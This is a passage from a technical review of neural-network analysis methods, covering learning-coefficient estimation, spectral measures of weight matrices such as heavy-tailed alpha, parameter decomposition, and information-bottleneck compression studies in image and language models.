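The standard way to estimate an LLC, SGLD, leaves the safe region because it adds random noise at every step and the noise accumulates. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise moves a typical weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04 after 160 steps. Ji and colleagues found that the weights of Pythia-1B had moved by about three times their typical size, and none of the 48 sampling runs ended in the safe region. The pull toward low loss was around a thousand times weaker than the noise at each step, but it was strong enough to adapt the model to the few bracket strings in use. The loss often fell below its starting value, so nearly all the LLC estimates were negative.

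Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size required raising the spring's stiffness γ from the standard 100 to about 700,000. At that stiffness, the spring overwhelms the loss, so the samples reflect only the prior, which is the researchers' chosen bell curve around the trained weights. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing samples from the bell curve, discarding those outside the safe region and reweighting the rest by their loss.

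It is unclear how far this undermines the reward-model study. Wang and colleagues used a stiffness of 50,000, much smaller steps and a modified sampler on a different model. They acknowledge that they have little theoretical assurance that their samples follow the intended distribution.

Surprisingly, the uncontrolled sampler's output still correlated with a separate measure of learning. Ji and colleagues ran the sampler with an even weaker spring on every component at every checkpoint, and in the examples they examined closely, it wrecked the model's predictions. Their separate measure was how accurately a linear formula could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal activity. After they removed the overall time trend, the sampler's output had a median correlation of 0.60 with this measure, while the Fisher trace and gradient size had correlations near zero.

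This supports Murfet's reply that not every measure would show a developmental change. However, the size of a component's weights, which is quick to compute, reached a correlation of 0.51, and smaller weights went with more learning. This may be because the same amount of noise disturbs small weights more. The sampler was also poor at timing, with a correlation of only 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

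### How the theory does on the five checks

The estimator for the local learning coefficient (LLC) is accurate on linear networks, but it fails on Pythia-1B with standard settings. The replacement method used on Pythia-1B gives a count that never levels off, so researchers still can't assign a definite LLC to a component of a language model.

Singular learning theory has mostly held up in small networks. Murfet predicted a kind of training stage before anyone had observed it, and Wang and Murfet steered models toward either of two rules. These experiments make it more plausible that gradient descent favours a low LLC in small transformers, though nobody has proved that it must.

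Results in large networks are mixed. Using susceptibilities moved a 9-billion-parameter model in the intended direction. In Pythia-1B, measures of weight geometry and component importance rise and fall together, but mostly as a model-wide trend.

Singular learning theory's tools have not so far shown a clear advantage over simpler baselines. In the one large model where researchers separated the LLC estimate from the Fisher information, the LLC estimate added almost nothing. Patterning beat a crude correction for length, but its comparison with SteerRM is across different models, and it has not yet been tested against ordinary influence functions. However, several obvious measures missed changes that the sampler detected, so not just any measure would work.

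**Others have used these measurements only in research.** Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran Timaeus's public software for these measurements, and Cullen and colleagues used the LLC to study delayed generalization. The reward-model study is closer to engineering, but Murfet and George Wang, who helped develop patterning, carried it out themselves.

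## Spectral methods: reading a network from its weight matrices

Estimating a learning coefficient requires data to compute a loss, but people who download a model often get only its weights. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a theory for this situation, called heavy-tailed self-regularization, in which the eigenvalues of the weight matrices indicate how well a network was trained. Other researchers study the corresponding eigenvectors and ask whether each one does a separate job.

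### What training does to a spectrum

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, and every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The theory uses the eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW / N

which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. In a large random matrix they fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = M/N. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25, with practically none outside.

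Layers follow this law before training, when their weights are random. After training, many have a long tail of eigenvalues far above the upper edge. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, described the tail with a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues at size λ, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The number of eigenvalues above 100 is a tenth of the number above 10 when α is 2, but only a thousandth when α is 4.

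Power laws are common in physical systems whose parts are correlated at many scales. By analogy, Martin and colleagues expect that a network with a smaller alpha has captured more of the correlations in its data, such as those between distant groups of pixels, and so performs better. They acknowledge that "scale" is less well defined for images and text than for physical systems.

The cause of the tails is still uncertain. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) reviews possible explanations. Trained weight matrices don't have the enormous entries that would produce a heavy-tailed spectrum. Different architectures trained on the same data don't have similar exponents, so correlations in the data alone probably don't explain the tails. The paper's own model combines these correlations, the falling noise level during training, and structure in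 the eigenvectors.

### Fitting alpha

To fit alpha, one chooses a point λ_min where the tail begins, takes the k eigenvalues above it, and computes

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min)

If the average logarithm is 0.5, alpha is 3. Martin's software, WeightWatcher, picks the λ_min that gives the closest fit. Martin and colleagues say the method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 and becomes imprecise above 4.

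Sources disagree about which values of alpha are good. Martin and colleagues expect 2 to 4 in well-trained networks. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, use the same range and treat a layer above 4 as under-trained. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, give the range in the theory's literature as 2 to 6. A layer with an alpha of 5 is therefore healthy under the wider range but under-trained under the narrower one.

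It is also unclear whether the tails are power laws. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the power law with other curves in all 145 layers of GPT-2 Large. The comparison with a log-normal curve was inconclusive in every layer. A power law with an exponential cut-off fitted significantly better than a pure power law in 18 layers and significantly worse in none. In small networks trained on MNIST, where they could pool the eigenvalues of 100 copies, three alternatives clearly fitted better than the power law in every layer. The model that Hodgkinson and colleagues propose for weight matrices also has an exponential cut-off, so the theory's supporters have moved away from the pure power law. On the first check, alpha is easy to compute, but its value depends on where the tail is assumed to start and on the assumption that it follows a power law, which may be wrong.

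### Predictions within model families

Martin and colleagues analysed hundreds of public models without using training or test data. Their main measure was weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages over the layers. Within families of image classifiers, models with a lower weighted alpha tended to be more accurate. Kendall's rank correlation was −0.93 for six VGG models, −0.89 for 19 ResNets, and −1.0 for another five ResNets and for four DenseNets.

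Plain norms did nearly as well as weighted alpha. The average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue had the same correlation in three of the four families and a weaker one, −0.79, only among the 19 ResNets. This measure is related to the spectral bound that ranked networks backwards in the study by Jiang and colleagues, but averaging over layers removes the direct effect of depth. Counting layers, an even simpler baseline, would have ordered at least the extremes correctly in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, where the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest was the most accurate.

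Martin and colleagues advised caution in comparing different architectures, because alpha varies from layer to layer depending on the design. Their stronger claim was that unweighted alpha can reveal a badly trained model. OpenAI trained its first GPT on poorer data than GPT-2 Small, which has the same number of layers. Weighted alpha was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT-2 Small, so it wrongly ranked GPT as the better model. The norms also ranked GPT as better, because some of its layers had abnormally small weights. Unweighted alpha correctly identified GPT as the worse model, since early models such as GPT had many layers with alpha far above 6 and their improved successors had few.

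*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) reports a later counterexample. Verma replaced the normalization layers of GPT-2-style models with a function that squashes large signals. In a model with 3.78 billion parameters, this lowered the average alpha from 5.44 to 4.04, which should indicate a better model, but it also raised the loss on new text by 27.9%. Verma suggests that the squashing imposed structure on the weights that the model hadn't learned from data.

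### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, tried to give the theory a statistical basis. They treat everything before a network's last layer as a function that turns inputs into features. The features form a matrix Φ, with one row per training example, and the last layer multiplies Φ by its weights W to produce the outputs ΦW.

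Next they calculate how probable the correct training answers Y would be, given these features, if the last layer's weights were drawn from a bell curve. The negative logarithm of this probability is a free energy, which singular learning theory uses to compare solutions. It is low when the features make the correct answers easy to produce.

This calculation normally needs the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid it with two assumptions: the network reproduces its training answers exactly, so ΦW = Y, and W is the smallest matrix that achieves this. The terms that still involve the data are then the same for any two models trained on the same dataset, so they cancel in a comparison. What remains is

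F(W) = (λ/2m) tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

where m is the number of outputs and λ, which here is not an eigenvalue, sets how narrow the bell curve is. The trace (tr) is the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant (det) is their product. With the best choice of λ, the formula becomes

F = constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean)

If there are two eigenvalues and both are 1, the second term is 0. If they are 4 and 0.25, the arithmetic mean is 2.125, the geometric mean is 1, and the term is about 0.38. Lower is better, so the best possible spectrum is perfectly even and has no tail, which is surprising for a theory of why heavy tails are good. Wilson and colleagues explain that a network can't have an ideal spectrum and also fit complicated data, so the best trained network is the one that comes closest. On this account, a heavy tail is one of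 the downsides of fitting the data.

The table gives each measure's Spearman rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy. A useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation. The "older" weights are those that Martin and colleagues analysed, and the "current" weights come from improved training of the same architectures.

| Image classifiers | Alpha | Weighted alpha | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
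| ResNet, older weights | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| ResNet, current weights | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| DenseNet, older weights | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| DenseNet, current weights | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| All current models except the two groups below | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | −0.08 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Weighted alpha again worked well on the older weights, but much less well on the current ones, which were trained with better recipes. The free energy did much better on the current weights but failed for models with dropout before the last layer and for vision transformers. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents the last layer from forming complex correlations, and that a vision transformer doesn't divide neatly into features and a last layer.

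They compared the free energy with benchmark scores in two families of six language models each. The correlation was −0.66 for Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and −0.77 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 2 to 397 billion. With only six models, a random order would produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5. Parameter count alone would probably have ranked the Pythia models better, since larger models in such a family usually score higher.

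The derivation also doesn't cover these models, so the theorem doesn't explain the correlations, even if they are real. The derivation assumes squared error and a perfect fit to the training data, while language models train on a different loss and usually don't fit their data perfectly. Language models also have more possible output words than features, so Wilson and colleagues had to use a second version of the formula. Strictly, that version allows comparisons only between models with the same number of features, and the models they compared have different numbers.

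Wilson and colleagues also followed single networks through training. For ResNet-50 image classifiers, the free energy tracked the test error with correlations above 0.9 when they set λ using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, but the correlation was very poor when they recalculated λ at every checkpoint. The choice of λ explains part of the high correlation. For a spectrum of fixed shape, the free energy is lowest when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ. They set 1/λ to the mean eigenvalue at the best checkpoint, so the free energy has its minimum there almost automatically. The same algebra also explains their finding that test error is lowest when the tail reaches its theoretically optimal heaviness. They list the need to tune λ after the fact as a limitation.

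The results for Pythia don't have this problem, because both ways of setting λ worked. The correlations during training were above 0.96. But Pythia's test error falls through most of training, so the number of training steps would probably correlate strongly with it too.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

The reparametrization test from the first section is easy to apply to these measures. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If its input is ten times as large, so is its output. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 therefore doesn't change the function the network computes.

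The eigenvalues of the first layer then grow by a factor of 100, and those of the next layer shrink by the same factor. Suppose the largest eigenvalue starts at 4 in both layers, and alpha is 3 in the first and 4 in the next. The table shows each measure before and after this change, with logarithms to base 10.

| Measure | First layer | Next layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 → 400 | 4 → 0.04 | 4 → 200.02 |
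| Its logarithm | 0.60 → 2.60 | 0.60 → −1.40 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Alpha | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
| Weighted alpha | 1.81 → 7.81 | 2.41 → −5.59 | 2.11 → 1.11 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make a layer's norms and weighted alpha arbitrarily large or small. Alpha doesn't change, because its formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues. They add that averaging over the layers doesn't help. That is true of weighted alpha and the plain norms, but not of the average log norm, one of the measures Martin and colleagues used, because the two changes cancel in the average.

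The free energy with the best λ also stays the same when a whole layer is rescaled, since it depends only on the ratio of two means. But both it and alpha change under a stricter test, which multiplies the incoming weights of a single ReLU unit by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. If the last layer has two units and eigenvalues of 1 and 1, the eigenvalues become 0.01 and 1, and the free energy rises by 0.81 although the network's outputs are the same. A defender could reply that the formula assumes the smallest weights that fit the data, which a rescaled layer usually doesn't have.

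A more general defence is that people don't rescale trained networks at random in practice. Ordinary training may keep the weights in a narrow range of sizes where a measure is informative, even though deliberate rescaling could make it misleading. The rescaling test shows that a measure can't be the reason a network works well, but the measure may still predict which ordinarily trained networks work well.

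### Resetting whole layers

Since rescaling leaves alpha unchanged, Mason-Williams and colleagues needed another way to change the weights while preserving the network's behaviour. They used Zhang, Bengio and Singer's finding that resetting some layers of a trained network to their initial weights has little effect on accuracy.

They trained 100 small networks on MNIST, each with six layers of weights. The average accuracy was 96.8%, and the average alpha of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Then they reset one layer at a time, either to its starting weights or to new random ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

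| Layer | Starting weights restored | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Returning layers 3 to 5 to their starting weights left the network's answers unchanged on 96% to 97% of test images. Giving any layer new random weights ruined the network's performance. Alpha didn't distinguish the two cases. Its values varied widely in both, mostly far above 6, and its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

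In larger models, many layers tolerate even new random weights. When Mason-Williams and colleagues randomized one of the main attention matrices in GPT-2 Large, next-word accuracy fell on average from 43.9% to 43.6%, while that matrix's alpha averaged 23. In Pythia-1B, however, restoring a layer's starting weights reduced accuracy from 47.7% to between 33% and 43%, depending on the type of layer, so these changes do not really preserve the model's function.

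The results rule out using alpha to tell whether a network depends on a particular layer. They are weaker evidence against using it to tell whether a layer is well trained, because a layer reset to its starting weights is untrained and a high alpha correctly describes it. Stronger evidence against that use is that 16.6% of random layers of the same size had an alpha between 2 and 6. The lowest value among 10,000 random layers was 3.5, so the narrower range of 2 to 4 would probably include far fewer of them.

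The experiment also provides little evidence about Wilson and colleagues' free energy, because their measure uses the last layer, where the changes did more harm than in the middle layers. Restoring that layer's starting weights lowered the MNIST networks' accuracy by 7 points, and giving it new random weights cut ResNet-34 and a vision transformer to about 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The two papers also agree on more than their titles suggest, because the comparisons in Wilson and colleagues' appendix show that alpha predicts poorly.

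### Training with a fixed spectrum

A more direct way to find out whether networks need a small alpha is to prevent them from having one. A weight matrix can be written as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions that go with them. Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed Σ so that alpha stayed between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and trained only the directions. The three groups reached similar accuracy on MNIST, about 90% for the highest range. This is below the 96.8% of ordinary training, which they attribute to the fixed singular values.

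In a related experiment, every singular value started at 1. Training only the directions gave 95.5% accuracy, while training everything gave 97.5%. The networks in which everything was trained ended with an average alpha of 34, far outside any range considered good. A network therefore doesn't need an alpha between 2 and 6 to reach high accuracy, at least on a task as easy as MNIST.

The networks with equal singular values had the lowest possible free energy, yet they did slightly worse than those whose singular values could change. This isn't a fair test of the theorem, which assumes a perfect fit to the training data.

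Most well-trained networks have an alpha in the expected range partly because of a convention about starting weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the spectrum at the start of training and found that a network's final alpha depended on its initial one. Standard starting weights led to final values between 2 and 6. Networks that started with a higher alpha also learned the task, and their alpha moved towards that range without always reaching it. Those that started with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn, so very heavy tails at the start do seem to be harmful.

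### Pruning and other uses

Heavy-tailed self-regularization does better on the fifth check than on the others. Researchers have used alpha to set each layer's learning rate and weight decay, to decide when to stop training, and to choose how much to prune each layer. Pruning deletes weights to make a model smaller. The pruning method, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, removes more weights from layers with a high alpha, on the theory that they are under-trained. Mahoney was one of the method's inventors, so its use of alpha isn't independent adoption.

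Mason-Williams and colleagues criticize the theory behind these methods but ran no pruning experiments, so their critique doesn't settle whether pruning by alpha is useful. That depends on whether it beats other ways of dividing the deletions among layers. They measured alpha after replacing a layer's weights, whereas a pruning method measures it in the trained layer. A rule can also work for reasons other than the ones its inventors give, as muP does.

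In the MNIST networks, however, the first layer had the highest alpha, at 4.8, so the rule would prune it most heavily, but resetting that layer to its starting weights did by far the most damage. This is evidence against the rule's rationale, although it comes from one small architecture, and tolerating a reset isn't the same as tolerating pruning.

Preen and Smith, who work on privacy and had no part in developing the theory, used the spectrum to estimate whether an attacker could tell that a certain person's record was in a model's training data. Hospitals and statistical agencies need to know this, but the best test simulates the attack and requires training many extra models, 64 in this study. Preen and Smith compared the test's results with stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It is high when a matrix stretches many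 directions about equally. In small networks trained on images and on tabular data, a higher stable rank went with more successful attacks, and it was a better guide than the generalization gap. A spectral measure other than alpha therefore beat a simple baseline at assessing a risk that is hard to judge from a test set.

### Singular vectors as units of computation

Alpha uses the singular values but not the directions. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained only the singular values, accuracy on MNIST reached 37%, compared with 95.5% when they trained only the directions. Most of what a network learns seems to be in the directions.

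Each singular value belongs to a pair of directions, one that the layer reads from and one that it writes to. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black asked whether these pairs are meaningful in GPT-2. They translated the directions into words with the matrix that the model uses to convert its internal state into scores for the next word. For many directions in the attention and MLP weights, the highest-scoring words shared an obvious theme. Removing a direction from the weights also lowered the model's scores for the matching words.

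This shows that many singular vectors carry meaning, but a recognizable theme is a loose test, and it doesn't show that each vector is a separate unit of the network's computation. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, and a matrix can't have more of them than it has dimensions. But networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer stores three equally important features in two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart. The singular value decomposition returns only two perpendicular directions, so it can't match all three features. The symmetry also makes the two singular values equal, so any perpendicular pair is equally valid.

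In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a more elaborate choice of directions, the Local Interaction Basis. They drew on singular learning theory's idea that many directions in a network make no difference to what it computes. Their method first discards directions in a layer's activity that have no effect on later layers. It then measures how small changes in one layer's activity alter the next layer's, and aligns the remaining directions with the singular vectors of that mapping. They wanted a description in which each feature affects only a few others.

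Bushnaq and colleagues compared the new basis with principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the activity varies most. In a network trained on modular addition and in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new basis found features that mattered more to the computation and interacted with fewer others. It brought no substantial improvement in language models, and they concluded that the method in its current form wasn't applicable to large language models. The method passed the second and fourth checks on small networks but failed the third and fourth on the networks it was meant for.

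### Decomposing the parameters

Some of the same researchers then gave up the requirement that the parts be perpendicular. In parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in January 2025, the network's whole list of parameters is a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

An optimizer searches for simple components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any given input. There can be more components than dimensions, and one component can span several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including one that stored more features than it had dimensions, the case where singular vectors fail. It also required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

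In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey released a second version. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction, as a pair of singular vectors does, but the directions of different pieces need not be at right angles. For every input, the method predicts which pieces the network needs, then shrinks the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. It was more stable than the first version and handled somewhat larger models. Later that year, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted it to transformers. Their version recovered the expected two-step induction circuit in a toy model and found pieces linked to concepts such as golf and basketball in the smallest GPT-2.

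In the toy models, researchers could compare the pieces with a known correct answer. GPT-2 has no known correct answer, so a piece that responds to golf is partly the same kind of evidence as Millidge and Black's lists of words. But the decomposition has to meet stricter conditions, because its pieces must add up to the model's weights and removing the pieces labeled unnecessary must preserve the model's output.

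## Information theory: mutual information and the compression hypothesis

Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and several colleagues studied the signals that pass through a network, rather than the weights that spectral methods examine. They measured how many bits of information each layer keeps about the input and about the correct answer. They claimed that a network first fits its training data and then slowly discards much of its information about the input, and that this compression explains why it does well on new data.

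### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is the number of bits that knowing one tells you, on average, about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The mutual information between X and Y equals H(X) − H(X|Y). The entropy H(X) is the number of bits it takes to identify X, and H(X|Y) is the number still needed by someone who already knows Y.

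Suppose a network receives one of four equally likely pictures, two of cats and two of dogs. It takes 2 bits to identify the picture and 1 bit to name the animal. Call the picture X, the animal Y and the state of a hidden layer Z. Ideally, the layer keeps the bit about the animal and drops the rest. Tishby and two colleagues turned this idea into an objective in 1999 and called it the information bottleneck. The best layer minimizes

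I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth.

| What the layer does | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective, β = 2 | Objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every picture its own state | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Has one state for cats and one for dogs | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Has two states, each shared by a cat and a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives every picture the same state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

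The best layer sorts the pictures by animal when β = 2, but β = 0.5 gives so little weight to information about the answer that the best layer's output doesn't depend on its input.

An information plane is a graph with I(X;Z) on one axis and I(Y;Z) on the other. Each layer is a point on it, and the point moves as the network trains. Mutual information suits this purpose because it stays the same under any reversible change to a layer's state, so rescaling the weights, which invalidated several earlier measures, can't affect it.

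### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted the information plane for small networks that gave a yes-or-no answer about 12 binary inputs. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated two states of a layer as identical if each unit's value fell into the same bin in both states.

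The network's layers gained information about the answer over the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands that followed. The switch came at about pass 350, when random differences between the gradients from different batches began to outweigh their agreement. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that this noise makes the weights wander, which erases irrelevant detail. They believed that this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

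One of their results fits the compression hypothesis badly. When they trained on only 5% of the possible inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the answer, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression. They also didn't measure information on a standard task. For MNIST, they checked only that the gradients changed in the same way and inferred compression from that.

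### What the bins measure

The network has 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely possible inputs, so identifying one takes 12 bits. The tanh function never gives the same output for two different numbers, and for practically any weights, no two inputs put a hidden layer in exactly the same state. The exact state therefore identifies the input, so I(X;Z) is 12 bits in every hidden layer before, during and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;Z) is infinite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that there is nothing to estimate, because the true value is known and doesn't depend on the network.

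The falling curve comes from the bins. Suppose a unit receives 1.0 for one input and 1.2 for another, and multiplies them by a weight before applying tanh. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are 0.46 and 0.54, which fall in different bins. With a weight of 3, they are 0.995 and 0.999, which both fall in the top bin. Binning then merges the two inputs in the estimate, although the unit gives them different outputs. The last hidden layer has three units. If growing weights push all three to the ends of their range, the layer can occupy at most 2³ = 8 combinations of bins, so the estimate can't exceed 3 bits, although the true value is still 12 bits.

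Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation with bins of several sizes and got very different curves for the same network. With bins 0.0001 wide, the estimate stayed at about 12 bits in every hidden layer for almost all of training. Even with bins this narrow, the estimate fell in the last hidden layer towards the end, so it reflected some real change in the network.

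Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that mutual information reveals little about an exact function, and they recommended treating a network's outputs as noisy. This discards fine differences that the network keeps, since later layers receive the unrounded values and can use them. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different mutual information once noise is added to their hidden layers. The noisy version therefore fails the reparametrization test. True mutual information passes it, but in these networks only because it never changes.

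### Compression without generalization, and the reverse

In a paper first presented in 2018, Saxe and colleagues also tested the claims about training. They repeated the original experiment and saw the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, whose output has no upper limit, and the compression disappeared from every layer except the last, which still used a bounded function. The same happened in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated mutual information without using bins.

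If compression caused generalization, the two should occur together. Saxe and colleagues found all four combinations.

| Network | Compresses? | Does well on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, trained on 85% of the inputs | yes | yes |
| tanh, trained on 30% of the inputs | yes | no |
| Linear | no | yes |
| Linear, sized to match its number of examples | no | no |

Training with the whole dataset at every step removes the random differences between batches. The tanh networks trained this way compressed just as much, so batch noise can't be the cause of the compression. The change in the gradients occurred in every network, including those that never compressed, so it wasn't evidence of compression on MNIST.

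Part of the compression hypothesis held up. When some of the inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about those inputs. But they lost it while learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards, and their total information about the input could rise at the same time.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response during peer review entitled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused the critics of estimating mutual information incorrectly and gave an example of a ReLU network with two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group then found compression in the disputed example using a different estimator.

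Later studies had conflicting results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) adapted the bins to each network's activity and found compression without squashing functions. The amount varied greatly with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in image networks, even with tanh. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, list 21 studies. Six observed compression, six didn't, and nine had mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the six negative studies, a study of infinitely wide networks.

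That is a poor record for a claim about deep networks in general. But most of these studies used different estimators as well as different networks, so we can't tell from the count how much each contributed to the disagreement.

### Noisy and low-precision networks

One solution is to change the network so that its mutual information is neither infinite nor constant. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during training and afterward. An image network with modest noise made about 50 mistakes on MNIST, the same as without noise, so the change seems harmless. Because the noise is part of the network, the mutual information is a property of the network rather than of how it is measured.

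Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated compression with a single noisy tanh unit, which they trained on four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, to separate 3 from the others. At first the weight is zero and all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the mutual information between input and output rises towards 2 bits. With further training, the three outputs of the first class move together at the bottom of the unit's range, where the noise makes them hard to distinguish. If they merged completely, only 0.81 bits would remain. In this example and in the larger networks they tested, the information fell when the representations of inputs from the same class clustered together.

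Compression did occur in a network with noisy tanh units on the original 12-input task. Constraining the weights to keep the units away from the ends of their range removed almost all of the compression, and accuracy on new data rose from 97% to 98%. Loss on new data began to rise after about 3,200 passes in the unconstrained network but not in the constrained one. This is only one small task, but the experiment intervened directly on compression, and the result suggests that compression is not the cause of good generalization.

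Goldfeld and colleagues proved that their estimator is accurate, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units. Even for the small network, their theorem required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million and checked that adding more made no difference. They also point out that one can detect clustering by measuring distances between a network's internal states. This simpler baseline worked on an MNIST network where binning whole layers revealed none.

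Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks whose units can take only 256 values. The number of possible states is then finite, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. On the 12-input task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU.

So the 2017 result was not purely an artefact of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't general. The exact method is also severely limited. On MNIST it gave informative results only when Lorenzen and colleagues included a bottleneck layer of two units, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training, because even with coarse rounding, ordinary layers have so many possible states that they lose almost no information.

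### The idea returns in language models

The maximum-information problem should be worse in language models, whose layers have thousands of units. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applied the theory to models with up to 32 billion parameters, using a "soft-entropy" estimator that Conklin developed earlier.

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, or vector, at every layer. The estimator scales each vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then compares the vector with 100 random reference directions and divides a total weight of 1 among them, giving more to the closer ones. Averaging these weights over all the tokens gives a probability distribution, and the estimator calculates its entropy. It then repeats the calculation for each kind of token separately. The average drop in entropy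 is the mutual information between the token and the layer.

Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "the". The vectors for "cat" give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and those for "the" give 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each token alone is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

In these measurements, X is the current token, alone or with up to three preceding tokens, and Y is the text that follows, cut to the same length. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. They treat a model as optimally compressed when the two are equal, meaning that it keeps only the information that helps prediction.

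The study followed OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Then, as the loss began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity held steady, as the 2017 theory predicts. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, SmolLM2, also failed to approach the optimum.

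Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Among the Pythia models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia had too little training and that the small OLMo2 had too much data for its size. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the small OLMo2 on 4 trillion. The explanation fits, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any model that doesn't compress has either too few parameters or too little data.

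### Which objections the new estimator answers

The soft-entropy estimator addresses two of the older complaints. Because it ignores the length of the vectors, large activations can't produce compression by filling the outermost bins, and researchers don't have to choose an upper limit for unbounded activations. The reference directions are random and don't depend on the data. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the values but not the two-phase path, which also appeared with two other collections of text.

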